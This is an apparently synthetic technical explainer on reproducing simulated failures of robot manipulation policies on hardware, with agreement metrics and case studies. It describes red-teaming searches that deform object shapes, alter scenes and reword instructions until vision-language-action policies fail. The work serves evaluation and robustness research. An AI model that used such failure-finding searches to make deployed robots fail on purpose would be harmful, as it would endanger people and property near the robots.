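# Reproducing Simulated Robot Policy Failures on Physical Hardware

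## What it means to reproduce a simulated failure

Robot manipulation is the branch of robotics concerned with grasping, moving and assembling objects. Engineers increasingly control robot arms with neural networks trained on demonstrations. They do much of their testing in simulation because physical attempts are slow, need a person to reset the table and sometimes break things. In some of these tests, a program searches for failures by varying the objects, lighting and layout of a simulated scene until the robot fails. Each failure is a prediction about the physical robot. Reproducing it means setting up the same situation with real objects and checking whether the robot fails there too. "Fails there too" can mean several things.

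In a hypothetical case, a robot arm is instructed to "put the mug on the shelf". A search in a simulator returns a tapered, 450-gram mug near the left edge of the table. The arm drops this mug in seven of ten simulated attempts, compared with one in ten for an ordinary mug in the middle of the table. The question is whether the real robot has the same weakness.

### Learned policies and why their results vary

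A policy is the learned controller that turns camera images, the robot's joint readings and usually a written instruction into motion. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks pretrained on images and text from the internet and then trained further on recorded robot demonstrations. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) write such a policy as $\pi(a \mid o, c)$, a probability distribution over actions $a$ given an observation $o$ and an instruction $c$. A rollout is one attempt at a task, during which the policy repeatedly receives an observation and outputs a short sequence of actions. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested safety on household tasks, using policies that computed a new sequence after every eight actions.

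The robot executes one sample from the policy's distribution of actions, so the same scene can end differently on two tries. Many policies produce motion by diffusion. They refine random numbers into a trajectory, and different random numbers may produce a different grasp. In *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on GR00T-N1.5, a VLA from Nvidia. They fixed the simulated scenes, varied only the policy's noise, and ran the same experiment ten times. With 50 rollouts per repeat, the success rate of one saved version of the network ranged from 12% to 28%. With 500 rollouts, it still ranged from 19.6% to 22.6%. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026), crediting a policy with the best of several samples instead of a single one raised its success rate from 31% to 48%, so the policy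 could produce good motions that a single sample often missed.

Hardware also adds variation. *CLIFT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, points out that nobody can reset a real table to an identical state. Small differences in placement, lighting or wear can make a task considerably easier or harder. If the mug stands two millimeters further left, for example, a finger may land on the handle, which changes everything the policy sees from then on. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with both simulated and physical tests, found that overall scores were stable over three physical rounds but scores on individual tasks varied more, especially for tasks with much contact or many steps.

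It therefore makes more sense to speak of a failure rate than of a verdict. Zhao and colleagues define it as

$$P^{\text{fail}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \mathbf{1}^{\text{succ}}(\zeta)\right]$$

where $\theta$ describes the situation, $\zeta$ is the course of one rollout, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}^{\text{succ}}$ equals 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The mug's seven drops in ten are an estimate of this number, and a rough one.

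### Where the search runs

The $\theta$ in the formula is the scenario, the full specification of a test situation: objects, poses, physical properties, lighting, camera, instruction and any disturbances. Three kinds of software can turn a scenario into a rollout.

A physics simulator models each object explicitly, with a shape, a mass and a friction coefficient. The engine advances the scene in steps of a few milliseconds, computes the forces wherever bodies touch, and renders images for the policy's cameras. Most of the benchmarks discussed below use MuJoCo or PhysX. These engines are very convenient for a search because they allow direct control of the scene. For example, making the mug heavier means changing one number.

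A reconstructed scene is a simulated copy of a real place, built from photographs, scans or video. In *Recova* (2026), a coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs programs, rebuilds a workstation from recordings of the real robot. It adjusts object positions and contact parameters until a replay of a recorded motion matches the real camera views. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) copies a low-cost arm's surroundings from a scan of the room and reconstructs about 60 household objects from photographs. In such a scene, the simulated mug would stand on a copy of the table where the real arm will work. A physics engine still computes how the objects move, and that motion depends on properties such as the mug's weight, which photographs don't show.

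A world model uses a learned model instead of a physics engine to predict future observations, usually video, from the current observation and the robot's actions. It generally has no setting for mass, so a search has to vary the model's inputs, such as the opening image, in which a heavy mug looks much like a light one. According to Hickok's review of the field, released world models often predict success on verified failures, so a search in such a model will miss real weaknesses.

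### How a search proceeds

Scenario search is an automated procedure for finding scenarios in which the policy fails in simulation. It repeatedly proposes scenarios, runs one or more simulated rollouts in each, and scores the scenarios. The score depends on a failure criterion, the rule for whether a rollout counts as a failure. The search produces a list of candidate failures, which are scenarios in which the policy failed in simulation but that nobody has yet tried on hardware.

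The simplest method is random sampling, which draws every scenario from the same distribution regardless of earlier scores. Zhao and colleagues use it as a baseline for an evolutionary search over 25 numbers, including object positions, the camera's pose, the lamp's position and the table's color. Each round proposes eight scenarios and runs the policy four times in each. An optimizer then shifts its sampling toward the scenarios that scored well. To avoid collecting many slight variations of one failure, the method also groups scenarios by the policy's internal activations at the start of the rollout, and gives higher scores to scenarios in groups where it has found few hard ones. A repair step corrects proposals that contradict the instruction, such as a bowl placed far from the plate it is supposed to be next to.

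*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for object shapes on which a policy performs badly. A similar search could produce the tapered mug. The method moves a few points on an object's surface, deforms the rest smoothly to follow, and runs the unchanged policy on the new shape from many starting poses. It keeps the shapes on which the policy does worst, perturbs a random subset of their points, and repeats. *ROBOGATE* (2026) instead maps where the boundary between success and failure lies as properties such as friction and mass change, concentrating its samples near that boundary.

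*ROBOMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy that searches for failures. This policy alters the scene step by step (a black table, then half the light, then a table of another size) and earns a reward when the manipulation policy fails. A more general version moves through a learned map of rollouts already labeled as successes or failures, and infers each new outcome from the nearest labeled example, which takes much less computation than simulating it. Because a failure predicted this way does not come from a rollout of that exact scenario, the first step in reproducing it is to run the scenario in the simulator.

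### Four levels of reproduction

Suppose an engineer 3D-prints the tapered mug, weights it to 450 grams, places it near the left edge of a real table and starts the robot. The result could match the simulation in four ways.

A simulated failure is reproduced with **the same outcome** if the rollout also fails on the robot by the same criterion. This is the easiest level to check, but a poor one to rely on. If the true chance of a drop were 0.7 both in simulation and on the robot, one simulated and one physical rollout would agree only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), even with a perfect simulator. Hickok found that paired episodes had the same outcome 66% of the time, with simulated and physical policies that were trained separately and object positions that did not match exactly.

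Agreement between simulation and hardware can also look stronger than it is. In a second experiment, Hickok ran five policies, with identical weights, through 45 matched layouts in simulation and on the arm. By the published counts, 99 simulated rollouts failed, and the robot failed in 89 of those cases. But it also failed in 57 of the 126 cases that had succeeded in simulation. Simulated failures did help predict real ones, but much less than "89 out of 99" suggests, and pooling strong and weak policies makes even this weaker relationship look stronger than it is. Agreement metrics are designed to correct for such effects.

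**The same failure stage.** The mug task breaks into reaching, grasping, lifting, carrying and placing. If the simulated arm drops the mug while carrying it and the real gripper misses the mug while grasping, both attempts fail, but at different stages. *DuoBench* (2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, reports the share of rollouts reaching each stage that complete it, and identifies the stage with the lowest share as the bottleneck. It reports this for both simulation and hardware, so readers can compare them. In Hickok's comparison of separately trained policies, when both failed, the type of failure (wrong object, failed grasp or bad placement) matched in 47% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.17.

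A real failure can match a simulated one in outcome and stage but have a different cause. For example, a robot might drop a tapered mug on the way to the shelf both in simulation and on hardware. In simulation, the mug slides because the policy grips the taper too high. On hardware, a reflection on the glaze leads the policy to misjudge the mug's width and close the fingers too loosely, so training it to grip lower would leave the real fault in place. Establishing a cause requires changing the suspected factor, holding the rest fixed and checking whether the failure goes away in both settings. One such test would add clear grip tape to the real mug's taper and raise the friction in the simulator. Few studies go this far. Goel and colleagues state that their method does not aim to explain why its shapes cause a policy to fail.

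**The same change in failure rate.** This level compares the scenario's failure rate with that of an ordinary scenario, both in simulation and on hardware. If the real arm drops the tapered mug six times in ten and the ordinary mug just as often, the simulated failure recurs more often than not, but the search has found nothing special about tapered mugs. If it drops the tapered mug four times in ten and the ordinary one never, a single physical trial would probably have ended in success, but the scenario may well make the robot worse. In tests by Goel and colleagues, the change carried over to hardware. A policy that plugs in a connector succeeded 96% of the time in simulation with the normal plug and 25% with a deformed one. With printed plugs on a real arm, the rates were 90% and 22.5%.

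Changing a scene can also affect the robot and the simulation differently, even when their results in the original scene are similar. Peng and colleagues ran π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, 30 times each in a simulated cluttered tabletop scene and a physical copy. It succeeded 24 times in simulation and 26 times on the robot, with no safety violations in either. After they recolored the target object or moved the objects, there were still no violations in 30 simulated rollouts, but there were 17 on the robot. Across their twelve matched conditions, simulated and physical violation rates were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.09), although some unsafe acts, such as knocking an object over before opening a drawer, appeared in both. The scenes matched only approximately, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

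A result can satisfy a later level without satisfying the earlier ones. For example, a real robot might drop the tapered mug far more often than the ordinary one because of the reflection, which satisfies the fourth level but not the third. The change in rate is enough for someone deciding whether to let the robot handle such mugs, but someone trying to repair the policy needs to know the cause.

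### Four sources of a simulated failure

When a simulated mug hits the table, the fault may lie with the policy, the simulated physics, the rendered images or the failure criterion. Only a policy fault is a finding about the robot, because the other three are defects in the test. A search that uses only the score cannot determine which of the four caused the failure.

A simulated failure may come from the policy, if it chose a grip that would lose this mug on any table, or from the physics, if the mug moved in a way that a real mug would not. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a can that a policy had correctly placed in a basket. A contact error in the physics engine then raised the can's speed from 0.2 to 22 meters per second while no part of the robot was touching it, and the benchmark recorded a failure. Wrong parameter values, such as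 a friction coefficient too low for glazed ceramic, cause less dramatic errors and can also hide failures. Hickok's real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock aside, and a policy that put a single object in the bin in nine of nine simulated attempts succeeded in three of nine on the real arm.

Rendering can cause a simulated failure because the policy acts on the rendered images. In Hickok's simulator, new backgrounds and robot colors cut one policy's success rate from 39% to 18% and left another's unchanged. A rendered table that differs from the real one could also make a policy fail, in response to an image the real robot's cameras would never capture. In a world model, rendering errors are hard to separate from physics errors because one network predicts both how the mug looks and how it falls.

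The failure criterion can also be wrong. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the hand-written rules that score 142 tasks in three simulated benchmarks and found 61 defects. Forty made rules accept incomplete work, which hides failures from a search, and the other 21 made rules reject work that satisfied the instruction. In one task, the robot had to pick up two bottles, one with each arm, but the rule recorded a failure unless both also ended up at the center of the table. Rescoring the same rollouts with repaired rules changed up to 9.1% of a policy's verdicts. In the mug example, a rule that counts any loss of contact as a drop could record a failure when the policy had only set the mug down to get a better grip.

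A physical trial replaces the simulator's physics and images with real ones, but someone still has to transfer the failure criterion to the real robot. Peng and colleagues' automatic monitor relies on the simulator's internal state, so a human operator judged the rollouts on the real robot.

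## Measuring agreement between simulated and real outcomes

Researchers usually compare simulators with real robots to choose between policies. They run several policies in both settings, measure each policy's success rate over many rollouts, and report one or two numbers for how well the rates agree. Someone with a list of candidate failures instead needs to know how many of those scenarios will fail on the robot, and how many would have failed there anyway. The same experiments can provide this information if the published results include the outcome of each matched pair of rollouts.

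### Correlation and rank violation

Take $N$ policies with success rates $R_1,\dots,R_N$ on the robot and $S_1,\dots,S_N$ in simulation. The Pearson correlation coefficient measures how closely the points $(S_i, R_i)$ follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

The bars mark averages over the policies. A value of 1 means that all points lie on a rising line, 0 that there is no linear relationship, and −1 that they lie on a falling line. Spearman's rank correlation coefficient puts the policies' ranks into the same formula in place of their success rates. If no two policies tie, it simplifies to

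$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s rank in simulation and its rank on the robot.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, pointed out drawbacks of both. When the policies are about equally good, small chance differences can change Pearson's $r$ a lot. Spearman's $\rho$ penalizes swapping two nearly equal policies as heavily as swapping a good one and a bad one. For SIMPLER, their set of simulated versions of two common robot test setups, they therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

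$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

The indicator equals 1 if simulation puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order. For each policy, the formula takes the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy it is misordered with, and averages these gaps over all policies. An MMRV of 0 means simulation made no ordering mistakes.

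Here are the three statistics for three hypothetical policies and three hypothetical simulators:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 80% | 60% | 55% | | | |
| Simulator X | 90% | 50% | 60% | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.033 |
| Simulator Y | 60% | 90% | 50% | −0.09 | 0.50 | 0.133 |
| Simulator Z | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0 |

X and Y each swap one pair of policies, so they have the same Spearman coefficient. But X swaps B and C, which are 5 points apart on the robot, while Y swaps A and B, which are 20 points apart, so Y's MMRV is four times as large. Z ranks the policies perfectly, although its success rates are 40 to 50 points too low. Li and colleagues would have accepted this, since they wanted simulation to preserve relative performance and explicitly did not aim to reproduce a policy's behavior one-to-one.

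Good agreement between simulated and real results in one test doesn't guarantee it in another. *AutoEval* (2025), a system that runs and scores real trials with almost no human help, compared its results with SIMPLER's and found that the agreement depended on the policy. Open-π0, for example, did very badly at putting an eggplant in a sink in simulation but very well on a real robot. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculated correlations between 0.83 and 0.94 from SIMPLER's original data, but only 0.45 from AutoEval's trials.

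Viola also calculated how much a developer could lose by relying on a given correlation to choose policies. The loss is the difference in real success rate between the best policy for each task and the one with the highest simulated score, averaged over tasks. With $K$ policies, a correlation puts no limit on this loss unless $1-r^2 < 2.92/K$, so $r = 0.9$ is useless as a guarantee once there are fifteen policies. None of the 51 correlations that Viola collected from eleven robotics papers could rule out a loss of five percentage points. MMRV gives a better guarantee, since the loss is at most $K/2$ times its value when simulation has a single top policy on every task. These are worst cases, and simulators with random errors usually cause much smaller losses. Still, these statistics are meant to help developers choose a policy, and they guarantee less about that choice than their values suggest.

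### Why a perfect ranking says little about one failure

All three statistics compare success rates averaged over scenes, so they don't measure whether a policy fails in the same scenes in simulation and on the robot. Suppose a simulator matches every policy's real success rate exactly, and one policy fails in 20 of 100 scenes in simulation and in 20 of the same 100 scenes on the robot. The two sets of failures could be identical or have no scenes in common, and all three statistics would still be perfect. If simulation contains no information about which scenes are hard for the robot, about four of the 20 simulated failures will recur on the robot, because it fails in a fifth of all scenes.

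Success rates limit how many simulated failures can recur on the robot. *F4R* (2026) compared 24 policies, trained on eight tasks with three amounts of data, in reconstructed scenes and on a robot. The overall correlation was 0.76, but the best policy for hanging up a cup succeeded 80% of the time on the robot and 20% in simulation. If each of those simulated rollouts were paired with a physical one, at most a quarter of the simulated failures could recur, because the policy failed in 80% of simulated rollouts and only 20% of physical ones.

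Much closer agreement is possible. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 over 22 combinations of robot and task, with an average error of 0.04 in task scores. Both figures are again based on averages for whole tasks. *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026), which evaluates policies inside a video world model, notes that two simulators can have similar success rates while predicting success from different starting situations. It therefore also checks each simulated outcome against the matching physical one.

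The correlation between simulated and real scores can depend heavily on which starting positions are included, even for the same robot and simulator. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested policies on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a simulated copy of each. They gave partial credit for a successful grasp. To reduce noise, they used the same random seed in both settings and averaged 20 simulated starts within a two-centimeter square around each real starting position. For π0, a VLA that had to put the object in a box, the correlation between paired scores was 0.59 across four starting positions. Without the fourth position, which was the hardest, it dropped to −0.05. Essentially all of the correlation came from the fourth position being difficult both in simulation and on the real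 robot. Among the other three, simulated scores did not help predict which objects the robot would have trouble with. Badithela and colleagues call predicting the real outcome from one specific starting situation "extremely challenging".

### A two-by-two table from SO-101 Bench

Hickok's test of five policies on 45 matched layouts shows how a perfect ranking can coexist with many wrong predictions. Four of the policies were VLAs. The fifth was a coding agent that leaves the grasping to one of those VLAs, Galaxea 0.5. Simulation ranked all five exactly as the robot did, with a Spearman coefficient of 1.00, an MMRV of 0 and a Pearson correlation of 0.90. (With so few policies and layouts, the 95% confidence interval for MMRV still extends to 0.169.)

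Of the 225 pairs, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the robot. Together with the total number of successes in each setting, this gives the full table:

| | Robot succeeded | Robot failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation succeeded | 69 | 57 | 126 |
| Simulation failed | 10 | 89 | 99 |
| Total | 79 | 146 | 225 |

The reproduction rate is the share of simulated failures that also fail on hardware, here 89 of 99, or 90%. To interpret it, one needs the base failure rate, which is how often the robot fails in scenarios that nobody selected for failure. That was 146 of 225, or 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives the lift:

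$$\text{lift} = \frac{89/99}{146/225} = \frac{0.90}{0.65} \approx 1.4$$

A lift of 1 would mean that layouts that failed in simulation were no more likely than others to fail on the robot, so a lift of 1.4 is only a moderate improvement. Simulation also missed 57 of the 146 real failures (39%).

Lift has a ceiling, because the reproduction rate can't exceed 100%. The ceiling is 1 divided by the base failure rate, so it is low for a policy that fails most of the time. The published counts make it possible to work out a separate table for each policy:

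| Policy | Simulated failures | Also failed on robot | Base failure rate | Lift | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Galaxea 0.5 | 7 | 6 (86%) | 36% | 2.41 | 2.81 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 47% | 1.43 | 2.14 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 20 | 17 (85%) | 76% | 1.13 | 1.32 |
| π0.5 | 23 | 22 (96%) | 82% | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| MolmoAct2 | 34 | 34 (100%) | 84% | 1.18 | 1.18 |

MolmoAct2 has a perfect reproduction rate, but 18 of its 34 failures come from two tasks it never completed in simulation or on hardware: putting four objects in a bin and placing an object between two others. Those failures could be predicted without a simulator. The agent's lift is the most encouraging figure in the table because simulation identified layouts where the agent fails, even though it usually succeeds. However, the lift is based on only seven simulated failures. Six of them recurred on hardware, and the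 95% confidence interval for that proportion is 49% to 97%.

The breakdown also shows how much pooling inflates the overall lift. If each policy's simulated failures had been spread randomly across layouts, about 72 of the 99 would have coincided with a real failure. The actual count was 89, or 1.23 times as many, so some of the pooled lift of 1.4 arises because weak policies fail often both in simulation and on hardware.

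Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to scenario search. First, none of the 45 layouts came from a search. Hickok chose three for each combination of five kinds of task and three groups of objects, which makes 65% a fair estimate of the base failure rate for this set of policies and tasks. But a search keeps scenarios because they failed, so it tends to collect those where a simulator error or an unlucky sample caused the failure. The reproduction rate for scenarios found by search could therefore be well below 90%. Second, each policy attempted each layout only once in each setting, which gives only a very rough estimate of any one layout's failure rate.

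At least some of the missed failures have an identifiable cause. Simulation had 47 more successes than the robot, and the two bin tasks, where the real bin was lighter than the simulated one, account for 24 of them. Five of the agent's 16 real failures involved knocking the bin. Hickok had also shrunk many of the larger objects in simulation to between 0.7 and 0.9 times their real size, which probably made them easier to grasp.

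Hickok's comparison of two separately trained policies, which covered 906 episodes, shows the same contrast between averages and individual cases. Across 15 combinations of task and object group, the policies' success rates had a correlation of 0.86. But in the task of placing one object next to another, the correlation between paired outcomes was −0.04, so a failure in simulation did not help predict the real outcome. The mix of failure types was also similar. With familiar objects, bad placement made up 69% of real failures and 62% of simulated ones. However, the types matched in only 47% of the 144 pairs where both policies failed. Because the two policies learned from different data, with the simulated one learning from half as much, they might well have failed in different ways even in a perfect simulator.

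### Whether the same changes do the same damage

Agreement can also be measured at a level between the average over all tasks and the single rollout, by checking whether the kinds of change that hurt a policy in simulation also hurt it on the robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) measured this for five policies in three simulated benchmarks, SIMPLER, REALM and VLA-Arena, using up to nine tabletop tasks, 11,800 simulated rollouts and 1,115 real ones. It tested four kinds of change: a different appearance, such as altered lighting or blur; a different layout; a reworded instruction; and an object to handle that the policy had not seen before.

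For each policy $m$ and kind of change $d$, the study defines a normalized perturbation sensitivity

$$I_{m,d} = \frac{\max_{d'} S_{m,d'} - S_{m,d}}{\max_{d'} S_{m,d'} - \min_{d'} S_{m,d'}}$$

where $S_{m,d}$ is the policy's success rate under that change. The least harmful kind of change gets a 0 and the most harmful a 1. Averaging over the policies gives a profile for each simulator, which one can compare with the robot's. The last three columns below compare how the policies performed in simulation and on the robot, averaged over the kinds of change.

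| | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New object | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.008 | 0.679 | 0.241 | 1.000 | | | |
| REALM | 0.000 | 0.644 | 0.473 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.095 | 1.000 | 0.031 | 0.297 | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.540 | 0.670 | 0.340 | not tested | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

REALM's profile is close to the robot's. In VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt performance most and new objects hurt it fairly little, whereas on the robot new objects hurt it most. A search for failures in VLA-Arena would therefore probably find too many caused by layout and too few caused by new objects. Someone who looked only at the tests with reworded instructions would miss this mismatch, because there VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the robot tests. Under changes in appearance, its Spearman coefficient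 was 0. SIMPLER's row is harder to interpret because SIMPLER has no test of new objects, so its results are scaled to a different worst case.

The sensitivity profile always stretches from 0 to 1 for each policy, so a simulator in which new objects lower a policy's score by five points can have the same profile as a robot on which they lower it by fifty. Each combination of policy, task and change had only five real rollouts. The REALM results come from a modified version, because the original layout test moved only the distractors and left the objects the robot had to handle in place. The study suggests that simulators with realistic sensitivity profiles also rank policies better, which is plausible, but three simulators are too few to establish it.

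Agreement improved when the policies received a little extra training in REALM. The average Spearman coefficient rose from 0.700 to 0.875, and the average error in the sensitivities fell from 0.110 to 0.041. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the sensitivities matched the robot's less well than with no extra training, perhaps because the policies had memorized the simulated tasks and no longer reacted to changes such as a reworded instruction. Extra training also changes the policy's weights, so someone investigating a particular failure would be testing a different policy in simulation unless the robot ran the retrained version too.

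### Unsafe outcomes

A policy can complete its task and still commit a safety violation, such as dropping or knocking over an object. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, simulation predicted success rates well but violation rates poorly. They ran three policies on two tasks, fetching an object from a cluttered table and opening a cabinet drawer. Each task had an original scene and altered versions, giving four settings and twelve combinations of policy and setting, with 30 rollouts each in simulation and on the robot. The correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for success, 0.88 for safe success (success without a violation), and near zero for violations. Simulation also ranked the three policies correctly by safe success in all four settings.

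On the cluttered table, there were no violations in 180 simulated rollouts and 57 in 180 real ones. With the cabinet, the totals were closer, at 46 in simulation and 66 on the robot, but the violations were distributed differently. In the altered scenes, π0.5 had 4 violations in simulation and 19 on the robot, while GR00T N1.6 had 9 in simulation and 4 on the robot. Some of the difference may come from how the operator scored the real rollouts.

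The cluttered table is the more troubling case for scenario search, because a search for violations has nothing to guide it if no scenario produces one. More simulation might not have helped, since each of seven policies ran 825 clutter rollouts in the full benchmark without a violation.

### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy is better? | MMRV, together with each policy's average success rate | Success rates of several policies in both settings |
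| Do simulated and real success rates rise and fall together? | Pearson correlation | The same |
| How far off are the simulated success rates? | Average absolute error | The same |
| Which kinds of change hurt the policy most? | Perturbation-sensitivity profile | Success rates for each kind of change |
| Does a simulated failure make a real one more likely? | Reproduction rate and lift, separately for each policy | Paired outcomes, including scenarios not selected for failure |
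| How many real failures does simulation miss? | Share of real failures that succeeded in simulation | Physical trials of scenarios that succeeded in simulation |
| Does the robot fail in the same way? | Agreement on failure type, corrected for chance | Labels for both rollouts in each joint failure |

Researchers should report the averages alongside MMRV because MMRV compares policies only within a task. Viola constructed an example in which a simulator orders three policies correctly on every task, and so has an MMRV of 0, but gives the highest average score to the policy that is worst overall. He recommends that researchers publish their full tables of simulated and real results, with the number of trials for each entry. For work on failures, the tables should also give results for each scenario. Without Hickok's paired counts, readers could not tell that his perfect ranking came with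 a lift of only 1.4.

The base failure rate is the number most likely to be missing, because measuring it takes robot time on scenarios that nobody expects to be interesting. If an engineer tests the real robot on ten heavy, tapered mugs found by a search and it drops eight, the reproduction rate is 80%. If it also drops six of ten ordinary mugs, the base failure rate is 60% and the lift is 1.3.

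## How often searched failures have recurred on robots

To measure a search's lift, an engineer needs to choose scenarios from its results without regard to how likely they are to fail, run repeated physical trials of them, and run trials of ordinary scenarios for comparison. None of the studies below did all three. Most aimed to show that a search produces useful training data, and tried a few of its results on a robot as a final check. The most informative of these checks used four 3D-printed objects.

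### Altered object shapes

Goel and colleagues, whose search deforms objects until a policy fails on them, tested two policies on hardware. One pushes a USB plug into a socket. Its input is 24 numbers describing the arm's joints, the gripper's pose and the target, without images or a description of the plug's shape. The other, Contact-GraspNet, proposes a grasp from a point cloud, a set of 3D points that depth cameras produce.

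Each search ran for ten rounds of ten candidate shapes and took between half an hour and four hours on one graphics card. The researchers simulated 128 attempts with each plug and 64 with each object to be grasped. They either picked the movable surface points by hand or had GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, choose them from four views of the object with numbered points. They asked GPT-4o to favor changes that would resemble real objects and make grasping harder for a policy. Across 22 household objects, the search using GPT-4o's points cut the grasping success rate by an average of 76% relative to the original objects. When the researchers limited how far the points could move, success rates still fell by 43% to 61%, depending on the task and policy.

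These searches produced many more bad shapes than the researchers tried on a robot. They printed two altered plugs, one altered mustard bottle and one altered screwdriver.

| Object | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal plug | 96% | 90% | 40 |
| Altered plug 1 | 25% | 22.5% | 40 |
| Altered plug 2 | 45% | 55% | 40 |
| Normal mustard bottle | not listed | 80% | 20 |
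| Altered mustard bottle | not listed | 30% | 20 |
| Normal screwdriver | not listed | 90% | 20 |
| Altered screwdriver | not listed | 35% | 20 |

Before printing an altered plug, the researchers split its shape into convex pieces, as they had done for the physics engine. This fixed the holes and very thin surfaces that kept some of the raw shapes from printing reliably, and it gave the real plug the same geometry as the simulated one. In each trial, the plug started from a random pose within a box that matched the starting poses used in training. The weakness found on a simulated Franka Panda arm also appeared on a different real arm, an xArm 6.

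The robot failed much more often with each of these four altered shapes than with the normal one. By Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions, gaps this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 such experiments if the change of shape made no difference. For the three plugs, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of six percentage points.

Rendering errors can't explain the failures with the plugs, because the insertion policy uses no images. The altered plugs could fit the socket, so the original policy was at fault. Goel and colleagues showed this by training the policy further in simulation, on one altered plug at a time together with the normal plug, and running the results on the real arm. Success rose from 22.5% to 90% with the first altered plug and from 55% to 82.5% with the second. They did no such follow-up for the bottle and the screwdriver,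 so part of the drop there may be because the altered versions are harder for any policy to hold.

The grasping tests also provide less evidence about the simulator. Goel and colleagues describe the physical drops as consistent with simulation but don't list simulated success rates for these two shapes. In simulation, the arm lifted the object and shook it sideways by ten centimeters, and a slip counted as a failure. For the physical trials, they mention no shake and a single depth camera, compared with six in simulation.

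Three of the four failures reproduced on the robot by the rule Goel and colleagues used for simulated failures, and all four did if a clearly higher failure rate is enough. Their rule calls a failure catastrophic if the policy succeeds at most half as often with the altered object as with the normal one. The second altered plug met this definition in simulation, with a success rate of 45% against a limit of 48%, but not on the robot, with 55% against a limit of 45%.

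Even four out of four leaves a lot of uncertainty about the other shapes that such searches return. If only 40% of them caused failures on hardware, four randomly chosen shapes would all do so about 2.6% of the time ($0.4^4$). This is just above the 2.5% cutoff for a two-sided 95% confidence interval, so the interval runs from about 40% to 100%. For three out of four, it runs from 19% to 99%.

Both intervals are valid only if the shapes were chosen at random, and Goel and colleagues don't say how they chose them. The first altered plug was probably the final result of a search with hand-picked points, since its simulated success rate of 25% matches the lowest rate that search reached. The second can't have been the worst shape from any reported search for this policy, because all of those searches reached success rates below 40%. The bottle and the screwdriver are two of 22 objects. The researchers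 may have had harmless reasons for these choices, such as ease of printing. But if they preferred shapes whose failures looked physically plausible, the reproduction rate for the rest could be below 40%. They caution that transfer to hardware "cannot be assumed universally across all tasks and object types".

### Reworded instructions

An instruction is the same text in simulation and on a robot, whereas a printed plug can differ from the simulated one. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) searches for wordings that make a VLA fail at a task it can otherwise do. A language model rewrites the instruction in one of eight styles, such as slang, rare vocabulary or unnecessary step-by-step directions. The search then estimates the policy's success rate $p$ with the new wording in simulation and keeps the instruction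 with the highest $p(1-p)$ in each style. This score peaks when the policy succeeds half the time, so the search favors wordings that cause inconsistent results over those that cause the most failures.

For the hardware test, Srikanth and colleagues built simulated copies of two tasks, pushing a Coke can and pushing a sponge, and ran three rounds of search. They then gave some of the resulting instructions to a real Kinova arm, whose policy had learned from 50 physical demonstrations. The published counts cover only the can:

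| Instruction | Failures in simulation | Failures on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Found 1 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Found 2 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Found 3 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Found 4 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The first instruction clearly reproduced the simulated failure, and the robot failed more often than the simulation had. With the second, the robot failed only once more than with the original instruction. The third result is less certain. The robot failed five times, compared with once for the original, but with ten trials each, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The fourth instruction caused no failures in simulation or on the robot. The search accepts any instruction for a style that has none yet, so it may have kept this one because it found nothing better for that style.

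Simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 14 percentage points over the five instructions, and the four instructions found by the search ranked in a compatible order in simulation and on the robot. That is encouraging for a search that ran only three rounds. However, Srikanth and colleagues don't explain how they chose these four from the search results, which could include up to eight instructions per task. They write that they tested three but list four.

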